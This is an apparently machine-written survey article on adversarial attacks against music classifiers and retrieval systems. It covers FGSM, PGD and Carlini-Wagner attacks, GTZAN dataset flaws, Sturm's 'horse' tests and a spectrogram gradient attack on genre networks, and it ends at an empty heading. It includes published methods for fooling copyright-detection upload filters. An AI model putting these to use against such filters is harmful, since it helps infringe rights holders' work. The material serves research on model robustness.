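# Adversarial attacks on music information retrieval systems

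## How music retrieval systems work and what an attack on one is

Music information retrieval (MIR) systems label, match, search and recommend music from its audio. Streaming services use them to sort and suggest songs, and video platforms use them to find copyrighted recordings in uploads. An adversarial attack on such a system is a small, deliberate change to a recording that makes the system fail while a listener still hears the same piece. Researchers first described the phenomenon in image classifiers in 2013. Work on speech and music followed, but *MAIA* (2025), which introduces one of the newer attacks, still describes music as underexplored compared with images and speech.

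### The tasks

MIR systems differ in how closely a result must resemble the query. *Audio-based Musical Version Identification* (Yesiler, Doras and colleagues, 2021) calls this specificity and orders the field's tasks by it.

An audio fingerprint is a compact code for recognising one particular recording. *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* (Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2019) describes a fingerprinting system as extracting many small codes from a piece of audio and looking each of them up in a library of known recordings. If enough codes match, the system treats the two recordings as the same. The published design of Shazam, the phone app that names songs, takes its codes from the positions of energy peaks across frequency and time, because peaks tend to survive background noise. Engineers call such a fingerprint robust, meaning that it withstands accidental damage,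 not necessarily damage designed to defeat the system.

Genre and instrument classification belong at the low end. The system picks a label from a fixed list, and two recordings with the same label may have little else in common. Much genre research relies on GTZAN, a dataset of 1,000 thirty-second excerpts in ten genres. Instrument labels are easier to justify than genre labels, because a clip of a solo accordion has one right answer, while listeners may disagree about whether a song is pop or rock.

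Cover song identification means finding other performances of the same composition, whatever their key, tempo or instruments. Fingerprinting does not work for this task because fingerprints stop matching when the tempo or pitch changes. Yesiler and colleagues prefer the word "versions", partly because "cover" goes back to record labels that had White musicians re-record the songs of Black musicians. They also show that a radio edit keeps nearly everything in the original, while a live performance may change the tempo, structure and instruments, and a remix may share only the melody and lyrics with its source.

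A music recommender ranks the songs in a catalogue by how well each one suits a listener or goes with another song. Many recommenders use listening histories, but an altered recording can directly mislead only those that analyse the audio itself.

### From waveform to answer

Digital audio is a list of numbers, each the height of the sound wave at one instant. A thirty-second mono excerpt sampled 22,050 times per second contains 661,500 numbers. Few systems work on these numbers directly. In *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015) built genre classifiers that process audio in a typical series of steps. The example below uses their settings to follow one recording through those steps.

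The first step is the short-time Fourier transform. The system cuts the waveform into windows of 1,024 samples, or 46 milliseconds, and fades each one in and out. A new window starts every 512 samples, so neighbours overlap by half. For each window, the transform gives the strength and phase of 513 frequencies between zero and 11,025 hertz. The system discards the phases and keeps the strengths as one column of a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the recording has at each frequency and moment. Kereliuk and colleagues fed the larger of their two network designs blocks of 100 columns. Each block holds 513 × 100 = 51,300 values and covers about 2.35 seconds of music.

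Many systems then compress the table. *Basic Filters for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Music* (2017) describes a typical input as two to four seconds of sound with 1,024 frequency rows, which a mel spectrogram reduces to about 80. The mel scale follows human pitch perception, which separates low frequencies more finely than high ones, so the system averages over wider groups of rows at higher frequencies. *Transfer learning for music classification and regression tasks* (2017) uses 96 mel bands because they approximate hearing and save computation, and also converts the energies to decibels.

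The conversion to decibels matters for attacks because, on a logarithmic scale, doubling a nearly silent value raises it by as much as doubling a loud one. A faint sound in a quiet band can therefore change the network's input substantially, even when a listener is unlikely to notice it.

The network is a stack of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the values from the layer below and passes them through a simple non-linear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. In a convolutional network, the early layers slide small filters across the spectrogram. Kereliuk and colleagues used tall, narrow filters, 400 frequencies by 4 columns, because the harmonics of one note spread over a large part of the spectrum. The last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each of the ten genres, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The classifier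 does this for every block, averages the probabilities over the excerpt and returns the genre with the highest average. Fooling one block is therefore rarely enough to change the label, because the attacker has to shift the average.

A retrieval system returns recordings similar to a query instead of assigning it a label. It represents each recording by an embedding, a list of numbers that often comes from a late layer of a neural network, and stores the embeddings of the whole catalogue. When a query arrives, the system computes its embedding and returns the recordings whose embeddings are closest. Cover song identification and audio-based recommendation commonly work this way. The results depend on the other recordings in the catalogue as well as on the query, so the same change to a song may succeed as an attack in one catalogue and fail in another.

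Nearly every step in this chain is a smooth calculation, so anyone who has the model can compute the gradient of the final score, meaning how fast it rises or falls as each sample of the waveform changes. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, computed this gradient for a speech recogniser, through its preprocessing and back to the raw samples. Hand-designed features offer less protection than one might expect, since Saadatpanah and colleagues rewrote a Shazam-like fingerprint as a small neural network and attacked that.

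### Adversarial examples

Let $f$ be a classifier, $x$ a recording and $\delta$ the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds. The altered recording $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example if

$$f(x+\delta) \neq f(x) \quad \text{while } \delta \text{ is so small that a person judges } x \text{ unchanged.}$$

For retrieval, $f(x)$ is a ranked list instead of a label, and the attack succeeds if it pushes the right match out of the top results or a wrong one into them.

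A computer can check the left half of this definition. The right half is a human judgement, which most papers replace with a limit on the size of $\delta$. The right half also requires an original, so *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) does not count hidden voice commands as adversarial examples. A phone recognises these sounds as speech and a person does not, but they resemble no original recording. By the same rule, synthetic noise that a genre classifier confidently labels as jazz shows a flaw in the classifier but is not an adversarial example.

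Papers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the output changes as the attacker wants. This rate overstates the attack's effect when the model is already inaccurate. Carlini and Wagner point out that if any wrong answer counts as a success, a classifier with 80% accuracy needs no perturbation on the 20% of inputs it already gets wrong.

### What the attacker knows, wants and may change

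A threat model sets out these three things, and results under different threat models do not compare directly.

In a white-box attack the attacker uses the model's parameters and gradients. In a black-box attack the attacker has only the model's outputs, or lacks even those and relies on a transfer attack, which means computing a perturbation on a substitute model and then trying it on the target. Transfer can work because different models, even with different designs and training data, often fail on the same altered input. Carlini and Wagner defend the white-box assumption in their 2016 paper on the grounds that an outsider who can query a system can train a substitute for it.

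Transfer attacks are less effective than white-box attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers to resist perturbations, then tested them against both kinds of attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, accuracy was 46% under the strongest white-box attack and above 64% under transfer attacks. On handwritten digits, the figures were 89% and 95%. A white-box result is therefore closer to a worst case than to an estimate of what an outsider could do to a commercial service.

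An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. Untargeted attacks are of little interest in speech recognition, because a misspelt word in a transcript rarely helps an attacker, but in music they are often sufficient. For example, someone who uploads a copyrighted song only needs the matching system to fail to identify it. An artist who wants more recommendations needs a targeted attack, which moves a song close to recordings that the recommender already suggests often.

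Researchers, by contrast, attack systems to test what a model has learned. If a classifier's label changes from "classical" to "reggae" after an alteration that leaves the melody, lyrics and instruments intact, the classifier was responding to something other than those. Kereliuk and colleagues used attacks this way to investigate whether deep networks capture musical content better than older systems with hand-designed features.

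The last part of the threat model is the perturbation budget, which Mądry and colleagues formalise as a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes. Authors usually define the set by one of three distances:

- $L_0$ counts how many values the attacker altered, however large the alterations.
- $L_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared changes, so many tiny changes may still give a small total.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest single change. A limit $\epsilon$ on it lets the attacker alter every value, but none by more than $\epsilon$.

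None of these distance measures matches human perception, and Carlini and Wagner make the same point about images. For audio, it also matters how the file reaches the system. A perturbation played aloud must still work after passing through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone. An uploaded file skips these steps, which is one reason Saadatpanah and colleagues consider upload filters vulnerable.

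### The signal-to-noise ratio

Music papers mostly state the size of a perturbation as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the level of the original relative to the perturbation in decibels:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\lVert x \rVert_2}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}$$

A higher SNR means a smaller change. The perturbation's amplitude is $10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/20}$ times the signal's, which is one tenth at 20 dB and one hundredth at 40 dB. At 26.8 dB, the average in one of the experiments by Kereliuk and colleagues, it is about 4.6% of the signal's amplitude. Every additional 6 dB roughly halves the perturbation's amplitude.

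Figures from different papers may not be comparable because the papers measure perturbations differently. Kereliuk and colleagues compute the SNR on spectrogram values, whereas Carlini and Wagner compare the highest peak of the perturbation with the highest peak of the recording and write the result as a negative number. Carlini and Wagner's −31 dB is therefore not an SNR of 31 dB in the sense above, and the two measures can differ considerably for the same file.

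SNR can also mislead because it averages over the whole recording. Adding a steady hiss at one tenth of the music's amplitude to a thirty-second song gives an SNR of 20 dB. So does adding only a three-tenths-of-a-second burst of noise as loud as the music, because the burst has the music's full power for one hundredth of the time, yet a listener would hardly call the two kinds of noise equal. SNR also does not account for auditory masking, in which a loud sound hides a quieter one near it in time or frequency.

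### Why many tiny changes add up

It is not obvious that a change of a few per cent should do anything to a classifier that copes well with ordinary noise. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that rests on the sheer number of input values. Take a model that computes its score as a weighted sum $w^\top x$. After a perturbation $\eta$ the score is

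$$w^\top (x + \eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta.$$

If no value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the most harmful attack raises each value with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowers each value with a negative weight by $\epsilon$. With $n$ values and weights of average size $m$, this moves the score by $\epsilon m n$, so the effect grows in proportion to the number of values even though $\epsilon$ stays the same.

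Suppose, for illustration, that a genre score is a weighted sum of the 51,300 values in one spectrogram block, that each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that each value may shift by 0.01 in either direction. In the worst case, all the shifts move the score the same way. Each contributes 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the score changes by 5.13. If the signs of the shifts are random, most contributions cancel, and the score typically changes by 0.0001 times the square root of 51,300, or about 0.02.

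Both perturbations are equally large by any of the measures above, but the chosen one has more than 200 times the effect of the random noise. If the score is a logit and two genres were level before the attack, a shift of 5.13 in one of them changes the odds from even to about 169 to 1, while a shift of 0.02 leaves them almost even. Random noise would have to be about 47 dB louder to move the score as far as the chosen perturbation does.

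Goodfellow and colleagues checked the argument on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The worst-case perturbation raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They also found that training on randomly perturbed images did little to protect networks, which still got 86% to 90% of adversarial examples wrong, about as many as a network without such training.

### Three standard attacks

The step from a weighted sum to a neural network is short. A network has no single weight per input value, but it does have a gradient, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues uses the gradient as if it were the list of weights:

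$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $y$ is the correct label and $L$ is the loss, a number that is high when the model is wrong. The attacker computes how the loss changes with each input value, keeps only the sign of each change, and moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the desired label and moves every value in the direction that lowers it. The attack takes one gradient computation.

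Researchers disagree about whether real networks are linear enough for the explanation to hold. Many networks are built from pieces that are exactly linear up to a threshold, so their output surface consists of flat facets. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the explanation by finding the facets along the line from an input to its FGSM example. On a simple reading of the theory, both ends should lie on the same facet, but they lay on different ones. The adversarial direction also crossed more facets than a random one. The paper concludes that the theory's basic assumption is false.

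Carlini and Wagner, however, found in their 2016 paper that the logit of the target class changed almost linearly along the path from an original image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. The findings can both be right, since the logit can rise steadily along a path that crosses many facets. If so, a network is not literally linear around an input, but treating the effect of an attack as the sum of small aligned changes is still a fair approximation.

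Because the surface does bend, one large step along the gradient can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

At each round the attacker recomputes the gradient at the current point $x^t$ and takes a step of size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then replaces the result with the nearest allowed recording. With an $L_\infty$ budget, it clips every value to within $\epsilon$ of the original. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure 100,000 times from random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. Based on experiments with two sets of small images, they conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would find perturbations with much higher loss than PGD does.

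FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for the most damaging change within it. The method of Carlini and Wagner (C&W) turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that achieves a given wrong answer $t$:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot g(x+\delta), \qquad g(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

$Z(x')_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The term $g$ measures how far the target class's logit is below the highest other logit, and it stops decreasing once the target leads by a margin $\kappa$. From then on, only the first term matters, and the search just shrinks the perturbation. The constant $c$ balances the two terms. If it is too small, the attack fails, and if it is too large, the perturbation is larger than necessary, so the attacker searches for the smallest $c$ that works.

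The form of $g$ affects how large the perturbations are. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates and found that the worst, the ordinary training loss used in earlier attacks, produced perturbations about three times as large as the best. Their method is slow. In that comparison, they ran 20 rounds of search for $c$ with 10,000 gradient steps in each, whereas FGSM needs one step.

For speech, Carlini and Wagner kept this structure and added a ceiling on the peak level of the perturbation, which they lowered each time the attack succeeded. Every attack on their test recordings produced exactly the transcript they had chosen, with the perturbation on average 31 dB below the speech by their peak measure. One example took about an hour on a single graphics card. They also made the recogniser transcribe sentences from five-second clips of classical music that contained no speech. This took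 up to 20,000 steps, compared with 5,000 for speech, and a louder perturbation, whose highest peak was 20 dB below the music's, or about a tenth of its size.

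## 2012–2019: Genre classifiers that relied on cues unrelated to genre

Genre classifiers seemed to improve quickly in the 2000s. Reported accuracy on the GTZAN dataset rose from 61% in 2002 to more than 90% within ten years. The team that scored highest in a 2005 genre contest wondered whether machines already learned genres more efficiently than some people do. Bob Sturm, then at Aalborg University Copenhagen, doubted that the scores had much to do with genre. In *The State of the Art Ten Years After* (2014), he found that 91% of published experiments on genre recognition used the same design, in which a system labels excerpts and the experimenter counts how many labels match the dataset's.

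Sturm objected that a match shows only that the system reproduced the label, not how it did so. Kereliuk and colleagues, including Sturm, wrote that researchers tend to assume a system scores well either by chance or because it has learned the task. They pointed to a third possibility, that the system uses a confound, which is a cue that the training and test excerpts share only because of how the dataset was compiled and divided. *On Evaluation Validity in Music Autotagging* (2014) gives the example of a dataset in which all the excerpts with singing are loud and all the others are quiet. A system that measures only loudness would get a perfect score for detecting singers.

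### The faults in GTZAN

GTZAN came without a list of its contents, so Sturm compiled one, identifying 606 of the 1,000 excerpts by audio fingerprinting and 313 more by hand. *The GTZAN dataset* (2013) catalogues the dataset's faults. By then 100 published works had used GTZAN, and outside his own circle Sturm found only five with any sign that someone had listened to it. The excerpts come from at most 329 artists, but the builders of the 2005 contest system, who wrote one of the five, had the impression that no artist appeared twice.

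| Fault | Number found |
|---|---|
| Exact copies of another excerpt | 50 |
| Other excerpts taken from the same recording | 21 |
| Other versions of the same song | 13 |
| Excerpts whose label conflicts with listeners' tags | 93 |
| Distorted files | about 15 |

Duplicate excerpts inflate accuracy when one copy is in the training set and the other is in the test set, because a system that has memorized the first can label the second correctly. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an excerpt the label of the most similar training excerpt, finds a match at distance zero. If both copies are in the test set, the same result counts twice, which can raise or lower the score.

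Repeated artists matter more. All 100 blues excerpts come from nine artists, and more than a third of the reggae excerpts are by Bob Marley. A random split puts Marley excerpts in both the training and test sets, so a classifier that has learned to recognize his voice or the sound of his records will get many reggae excerpts right without learning anything about reggae in general.

Wrong labels should lower the score of a system that recognises genre, and Sturm estimated that a perfect system would score only about 94.5% on GTZAN. When the same artist appears repeatedly, however, wrong labels can raise the score of a system that recognises artists instead of genre. Sturm considers all eight Simply Red excerpts wrongly labelled "rock", so a system that recognises the band is marked correct for a label that listeners would dispute. The distorted files are too few to affect scores much, and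 he removed only two of them in his experiments.

To measure these effects, Sturm trained five systems on half of GTZAN and tested them on the other half. Removing the copies and the two distorted files made little difference to four of them, but the nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy fell from 63% to 60%. Keeping each artist's music within one half reduced the accuracy of all five by between 7 and 25 points and changed their ranking. MAPsCAT, which had come second on random splits, was no longer statistically distinguishable from two much simpler classifiers. This undercut a common defence of GTZAN, that its faults affect every system equally and so leave comparisons fair.

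The best of the five, SRCAM, approximates each test excerpt's features by combining those of the training excerpts, then picks the genre whose excerpts give the closest approximation. Its accuracy fell by 22 points. Its results on classical music still looked good until Sturm examined the individual errors, which included a Led Zeppelin song labelled "classical" and a movement of a Tchaikovsky symphony labelled "rock".

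Kereliuk and colleagues repeated the comparison with a neural network that had three layers of 500 units. They passed the trained network's internal values to a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the label. The combination scored 81.2% with a random split of GTZAN. Accuracy fell to 48.97% after they removed 70 copies and distorted files and divided the rest by hand so that no artist appeared in more than one part. They tried 16 variants with different layers, layer sizes and training settings, and every one lost between 28 and 37 percentage points.

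The faults may not account for all of the loss. The cleaned split had 443 training excerpts instead of 500, and its test excerpts were different and may have been harder. But the drop is large, and it agrees with Sturm's finding that most of the loss comes from separating the artists. The result also weakened earlier researchers' conclusion, based on random splits, that networks learn better features than engineers design. On the cleaned split, a basic classifier with hand-designed features beat all but one of the 16 network variants. The network's accuracy was still far above the 10% expected from guessing, so it had learned something, but accuracy alone is not enough to determine what it had learned.

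### The "horse" test

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but he was responding to involuntary cues from his questioners that told him when to stop. In *The "Horse" Inside* (2016), Sturm defines a "horse" as any system that appears to solve a problem but does not. Counting correct answers cannot expose a horse. The experimenter has to change something that should not affect the answers and see whether they change.

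Sturm first tested genre classifiers on filtered recordings in *Two Systems for Automatic Music Genre Recognition* (2012). One system, SRCAM, scored 82% on GTZAN. The other, AdaBFFs, followed the design of the 2005 contest system, combining thousands of very simple decision rules, and scored 78%. Sturm passed recordings through a bank of 94 narrow filters, each of which he could switch on or off, and added back the lowest frequencies. He reasoned that people recognise a genre equally well on AM and FM radio, so a system that recognises genre should tolerate such changes.

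Both systems correctly labelled a Western swing song by Bob Wills and the Texas Playboys as country. By changing the filter settings, Sturm got AdaBFFs to assign the song each of the ten genres and SRCAM to assign it eight. Each system gave four wrong labels even with settings that left most of the filters on. He listened to the results and judged that no person would make such mistakes.

In the paper's formal listening test, twenty people tried to identify the genres of excerpts that the systems had rated as highly representative. Instead of the filtered music, Sturm used random combinations of short loops from a music-making program, selected by each system's ratings. The participants had first labelled ten real excerpts without a mistake. Of the twenty selected excerpts, they labelled an average of 1.85 correctly, where guessing would give 2. One system's reggae excerpt had a loud banjo,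 and 90% of the participants called it country.

Sturm presented the full test in *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"* (2014), running two experiments on three leading systems. In the main experiment, as Kereliuk and colleagues summarise it, he applied random, minor filters to the test recordings. Each filter raised or lowered the same frequencies throughout a recording, like a fixed equaliser setting. He continued until a system's score was either perfect or no better than guessing, and achieved both results with systems trained on three different datasets. He also made each system apply every one of its labels to the same ten recordings.

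The perfect scores cast as much doubt as the poor ones on whether the systems recognise genre. If an equaliser setting can raise a system's score to 100% without adding any information about genre, a high score on the original recordings is weak evidence of genre recognition.

Sturm did not mean "horse" as an insult, and he explained in *On horses in MIR* (2014), a post for discussion at the field's main conference, that a horse may be adequate for some uses. One respondent blamed the datasets and suggested training on a very large collection and testing on a separate one. That would remove copies and quirks of a single collection, but Sturm had already argued in his GTZAN article that a large dataset can have the same kinds of fault as a small one.

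Others objected that a system should be free to use any correlation that works. Kereliuk and colleagues considered this circular, because the objectors inferred from a system's score that it had relevant knowledge, then used that knowledge to explain the score. They also argued that people search for music by qualities they can hear, so a system that describes music by other qualities may be of little use to them, even if it scores well.

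### Tempo and tuning

Filtering suits only some tasks. *On Evaluation Validity in Music Autotagging* applies it to detecting singing and stresses that the general idea is the "irrelevant transformation", any change that leaves the right answer the same. For rhythm, Sturm and his colleagues changed the tempo without changing the pitch. They tested a deep network trained on BALLROOM, a dataset of dance music. Kereliuk and colleagues report that tempo changes of at most 6% could raise the network's accuracy to 100% or reduce it to chance. At 120 beats per minute, 6% is about seven beats per minute, which does not turn one dance rhythm into another.

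*El Caballo Viejo* (2015) describes a similar result for a deep learning system trained to recognise Latin genres. Tempo changes within the same limit greatly improved or worsened its performance. The paper concludes that the system was using absolute durations to reproduce the labels. Many styles do have a usual tempo range, but a system that had learned the rhythmic pattern itself should still recognise it when it is played slightly faster or slower.

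In 2019, Qin and Lerch examined tuning, a less relevant cue, in *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*. Musicians usually tune the A above middle C to 440 hertz, but old instruments, taste or a cold room can shift it by a quarter-tone or more. These shifts do not change which genre listeners hear. Qin and Lerch trained a network on GTZAN and on FMA-small, a set of 8,000 clips in eight genres. They then shifted the pitch of the test clips by up to five semitones in either direction, with four to six steps per semitone, without changing the tempo.

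Accuracy was highest with no pitch shift, at 88.0% on GTZAN and 61.9% on FMA-small, and tended to fall as the shift grew. Qin and Lerch expected this, because large shifts make instruments sound unnatural and leave audible artefacts. But accuracy also recovered near every whole semitone and dipped in between, varying by up to about 10%, which they did not expect. Artefacts are an unlikely cause of this pattern, because a half-semitone shift alters the sound less than a whole-semitone shift but reduced accuracy more.

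Standard tuning explains the pattern. A shift of one semitone moves an A from 440 to about 466 hertz, the standard frequency of the next note up, so the whole piece remains in standard tuning. Half a semitone moves it to about 453 hertz, between two notes. The cycle was strong for pop, but the shifts had little effect on jazz. Qin and Lerch attribute this difference to synthesisers defaulting to 440 hertz, whereas players tune acoustic instruments themselves, which gives the network more varied examples of acoustic genres.

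When Qin and Lerch added clips with the same small shifts to the training data, the cycle disappeared. Many researchers already add pitch-shifted copies of music to their training data, but they usually shift it by whole semitones. Qin and Lerch warn that this could preserve the dependence on tuning, although they did not test it.

In his doctoral thesis, Francisco Rodriguez Algarra altered the frequency content of GTZAN and found that systems built on scattering transform features exploited information at inaudible frequencies. MAPsCAT, whose performance fell the most when Sturm separated the artists, also uses scattering transform features.

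### How much confounded cues explain

These experiments suggest that music classifiers are vulnerable partly because they learn whatever predicts the label in their training data, including cues that listeners ignore, and fail when those cues change. This fits the fall in accuracy when no artist appears in both the training and test data. It also helps researchers decide where to look for weaknesses and suggests remedies, such as varying the tuning of the training music.

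The evidence that these classifiers relied on cues unrelated to genre is uneven. In the filter test, the experimenter keeps trying changes until the score moves, so the test does not distinguish a system that relied on irrelevant cues from one that relied on sensible cues but reacted erratically to small changes. The tuning study is more specific because every clip received the same series of shifts, and the regular cycle points to a particular cue. But the cycle does not prove that tuning predicted genre in the training data. A network trained on little music outside standard tuning might simply classify such music poorly.

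Confounds also don't explain why such small changes are enough to fool a classifier. The system that detects singing by loudness relies entirely on a confound, yet fooling it on a loud song requires turning the volume down noticeably. Conversely, Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many tiny changes add up applies even to a model that uses only musically relevant input values.

The gradient attack in the 2015 paper by Kereliuk and colleagues reduced the classifier trained on the cleaned version of GTZAN, which had scored 49%, to the level of guessing. Removing copies and separating artists is therefore not a sufficient defence. But the cleaning removed only the faults that Sturm knew about, and cues such as tuning or inaudible frequencies may have remained, so the result does not show whether a model trained on data free of every confound would still be open to attack.

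## 2015: The first gradient attack on genre classifiers

In the filter tests, Sturm found a classifier's failures by trying random changes until its labels changed. Kereliuk and colleagues instead computed the changes, adapting a method already used on image classifiers. The method follows the gradient of the network's loss from the original input towards a chosen wrong label. Image classifiers take raw pixels, which still form an image after any alteration, but the genre classifiers took spectrograms, and an altered spectrogram usually matches no possible sound.

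### Why an altered spectrogram may have no sound

Neighbouring columns of the spectrogram cannot change independently because their windows overlap. Each window is 1,024 samples long and a new one starts every 512 samples, so nearly every sample belongs to two windows and affects two neighbouring columns. For example, no recording can produce a spectrogram with a loud chord in one column and silence in the columns on either side. The first half of the chord's window also belongs to the previous window and the second half to the next one, so the chord would appear in those columns too.

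*Time-Frequency Phase Retrieval for Audio* (Marafioti, Holighaus and Majdak, 2021) calls a table of strengths and phases consistent if it is the short-time Fourier transform of some signal. Inconsistent tables exist whenever the transform is redundant, meaning that the number of frequency channels divided by the step between windows is greater than one. Here the ratio is 1,024 / 512 = 2. Software can still convert an inconsistent table to audio, but the spectrogram of that audio will differ from the table. If an attacker ignores this difference, the audio may not fool the network even though the table does.

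The usual repair is the Griffin-Lim algorithm of 1984, which finds a signal whose spectrogram is close to a desired one. *GLA-Grad++* (Baoueb, Bie and colleagues, 2025) describes the algorithm as alternating between two steps. The first sets the strengths in the table to the desired values and keeps the current phases. The second converts the table to a waveform and back, which makes the columns consistent but moves the strengths away from the desired values. The algorithm normally starts from random phases and repeats both steps until the result settles. Marafioti and colleagues ran 100 rounds of a faster version.

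Kereliuk and colleagues started from the phases of the original recording and found that one round was enough. This is plausible because a small perturbation should leave the original phases nearly correct.

### One round of the attack

Let $X$ be the spectrogram of the original recording, $X^{(k)}$ the altered spectrogram after $k$ rounds, and $t$ the label the attacker wants. The loss $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to $t$, summed over the recording. Each round has four steps.

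1. The attacker moves every value of the spectrogram a little in the direction that lowers the loss for $t$:

$$V = X^{(k)} - \mu \nabla_X L(\theta, X^{(k)}, t)$$

2. Some values in $V$ may now be negative, which is impossible for the strength of a frequency, so the attacker sets them to zero.

3. One round of Griffin-Lim replaces the result with a spectrogram $W$ that real audio can have.

4. If $W$ is too far from the original, the attacker pulls it back. The largest allowed distance is $r = \lVert X \rVert_2 / 10^{\mathrm{SNR}/20}$, and the new spectrogram is

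$$X^{(k+1)} = \frac{W + \nu X}{1 + \nu}, \qquad \nu = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{\lVert W - X \rVert_2}{r} - 1\Big)$$

If $W$ is within the limit, $\nu$ is zero and $W$ is unchanged. If $W$ is twice as far from the original as the limit allows, $\nu$ is 1 and the result is the midpoint between $W$ and the original, which is exactly on the limit. The attack stops when the network's average confidence in $t$ reaches a threshold or after a fixed number of rounds.

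The published algorithm has a plus sign before the gradient in the first step. This must be a mistake, because Kereliuk and colleagues define the attack as gradient descent on the loss for the desired label, and a plus sign would push the recording away from that label. *End-to-End Adversarial White Box Attacks on Music Instrument Classification* (Prinz and Flexer, 2020) uses a minus sign in its targeted attacks and avoids the projection by computing the change on the waveform itself.

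Whenever the limit takes effect, the fourth step can partly undo the third, because an average of two valid spectrograms is not always valid. The attacker's final audio may then have a slightly different spectrogram from the one the network scored.

### Results on GTZAN

The first target was the system combining a neural network with a random forest that had scored 49% on the cleaned version of GTZAN. Its network is fully connected and processes one column of the spectrogram at a time. For each of the 290 test excerpts, the attacker picked one of the ten genres at random and ran up to 100 rounds, aiming for a confidence of 0.9 in that genre. The attack had to keep the SNR at or above 15 dB, which allows a perturbation of up to about 18% of the music's amplitude.

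The attack reduced accuracy to chance with an average SNR of 23 dB, which means the perturbation was about 7% of the signal's amplitude. Accuracy would have been about 10% even if every excerpt had been classified as the attacker intended, because the attack chose target genres at random and a tenth of them were correct. The attack computed its gradients only on the network, but the perturbations also fooled the random forest that made the final decision.

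With the same settings, the attacker could make the system label every excerpt correctly, wrongly or as jazz. *Deep Learning, Audio Adversaries, and Music Content Analysis* (Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen, 2015), a conference paper on the same attack, also showed that a simple filter on the input did not neutralise it.

In another experiment, the attacker tried to make the classifier assign each of the ten genre labels to each of ten excerpts from Sturm's "horse" test. The attack reached the required confidence in all but one case. For a confidence of 0.5, the average SNR was 34.5 dB, which means the perturbation had about 1.9% of the signal's amplitude. For a confidence of 0.9, the average was 26.8 dB, a perturbation about 2.4 times as large. The perturbation needed also varied by label. At the lower confidence, the Rolling Stones' "Wild Horses" was classified as disco at 40 dB, but classifying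 it as blues required a perturbation three times as large, at 30 dB.

Kereliuk and colleagues published the altered excerpts and described the changes as "certainly perceptible", unlike those that other researchers had reported for images. Without basing it on a listening test, they also judged the distortion very minor and heard no difference in the pitches, rhythm, lyrics, instruments, dynamics or style. The examples therefore meet a looser standard than the usual definition of an adversarial example, because a listener may notice the alteration but has no reason to assign the recording a different genre.

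A network classified an altered excerpt from the finale of Mozart's Symphony No. 39 as reggae at 21.1 dB. The excerpt's spectrum differed from the original mainly at high frequencies. Kereliuk and colleagues found the same in other examples and inferred that high-frequency energy strongly affects the networks' decisions, although it matters little to the musical content.

Part of the reason may be that the networks divide each frequency's value by its standard deviation in the training data. High frequencies are usually quiet in music and vary little in absolute terms, so a change of a given size alters the scaled input more there than in the louder bass and middle range. A gradient attack will favour high frequencies even if the network has learned nothing special about them.

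### A convolutional network that was harder to fool

The second dataset was the Latin Music Database, a private collection of 3,229 tracks in ten categories. Kereliuk and colleagues used the first 30 seconds of each track and again kept each artist's music within one part of the data. The networks did much better on this dataset than a basic classifier with hand-designed features, unlike on GTZAN, so they had learned something from this music that those features did not capture.

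The attack was less effective on the convolutional network, which processes 100 columns at once. With random target labels, a required confidence of 0.9 and the 15 dB limit, accuracy fell from 63% to 41%. The average SNR was 15.8 dB, which suggests that the attack often reached the limit before producing the target label. When Kereliuk and colleagues lowered the required confidence to 0.5 and effectively removed the SNR limit by setting it to −300 dB, accuracy fell to 28%, with an average SNR of 11.2 dB.

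They then tried to force a wrong label on every excerpt, again without an effective limit on the size of the perturbations. The fully connected network dropped from 63% to 3% at an average SNR of 37.8 dB, which means the perturbations had about 1.3% of the music's amplitude. The convolutional network dropped to 21% at 9.6 dB, or about 33% of the music's amplitude. A 33% change is hard to call small, so many of the convolutional network's errors are not adversarial examples in the ordinary sense.

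Kereliuk and colleagues did not know why the convolutional network resisted the attack better. The number of inputs cannot be the reason, because Goodfellow and colleagues' argument implies that a network that bases each decision on 51,300 values should be easier to fool than one that uses 513, if nothing else differs.

Some of the apparent robustness may also come from a weak search. An attacker allowed to change a recording without limit can always succeed, for example by replacing it with a song from another genre. The search therefore failed on the 21% of excerpts that kept their correct label, and a better search might also have found much smaller perturbations for the rest.

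### Training on attacked music

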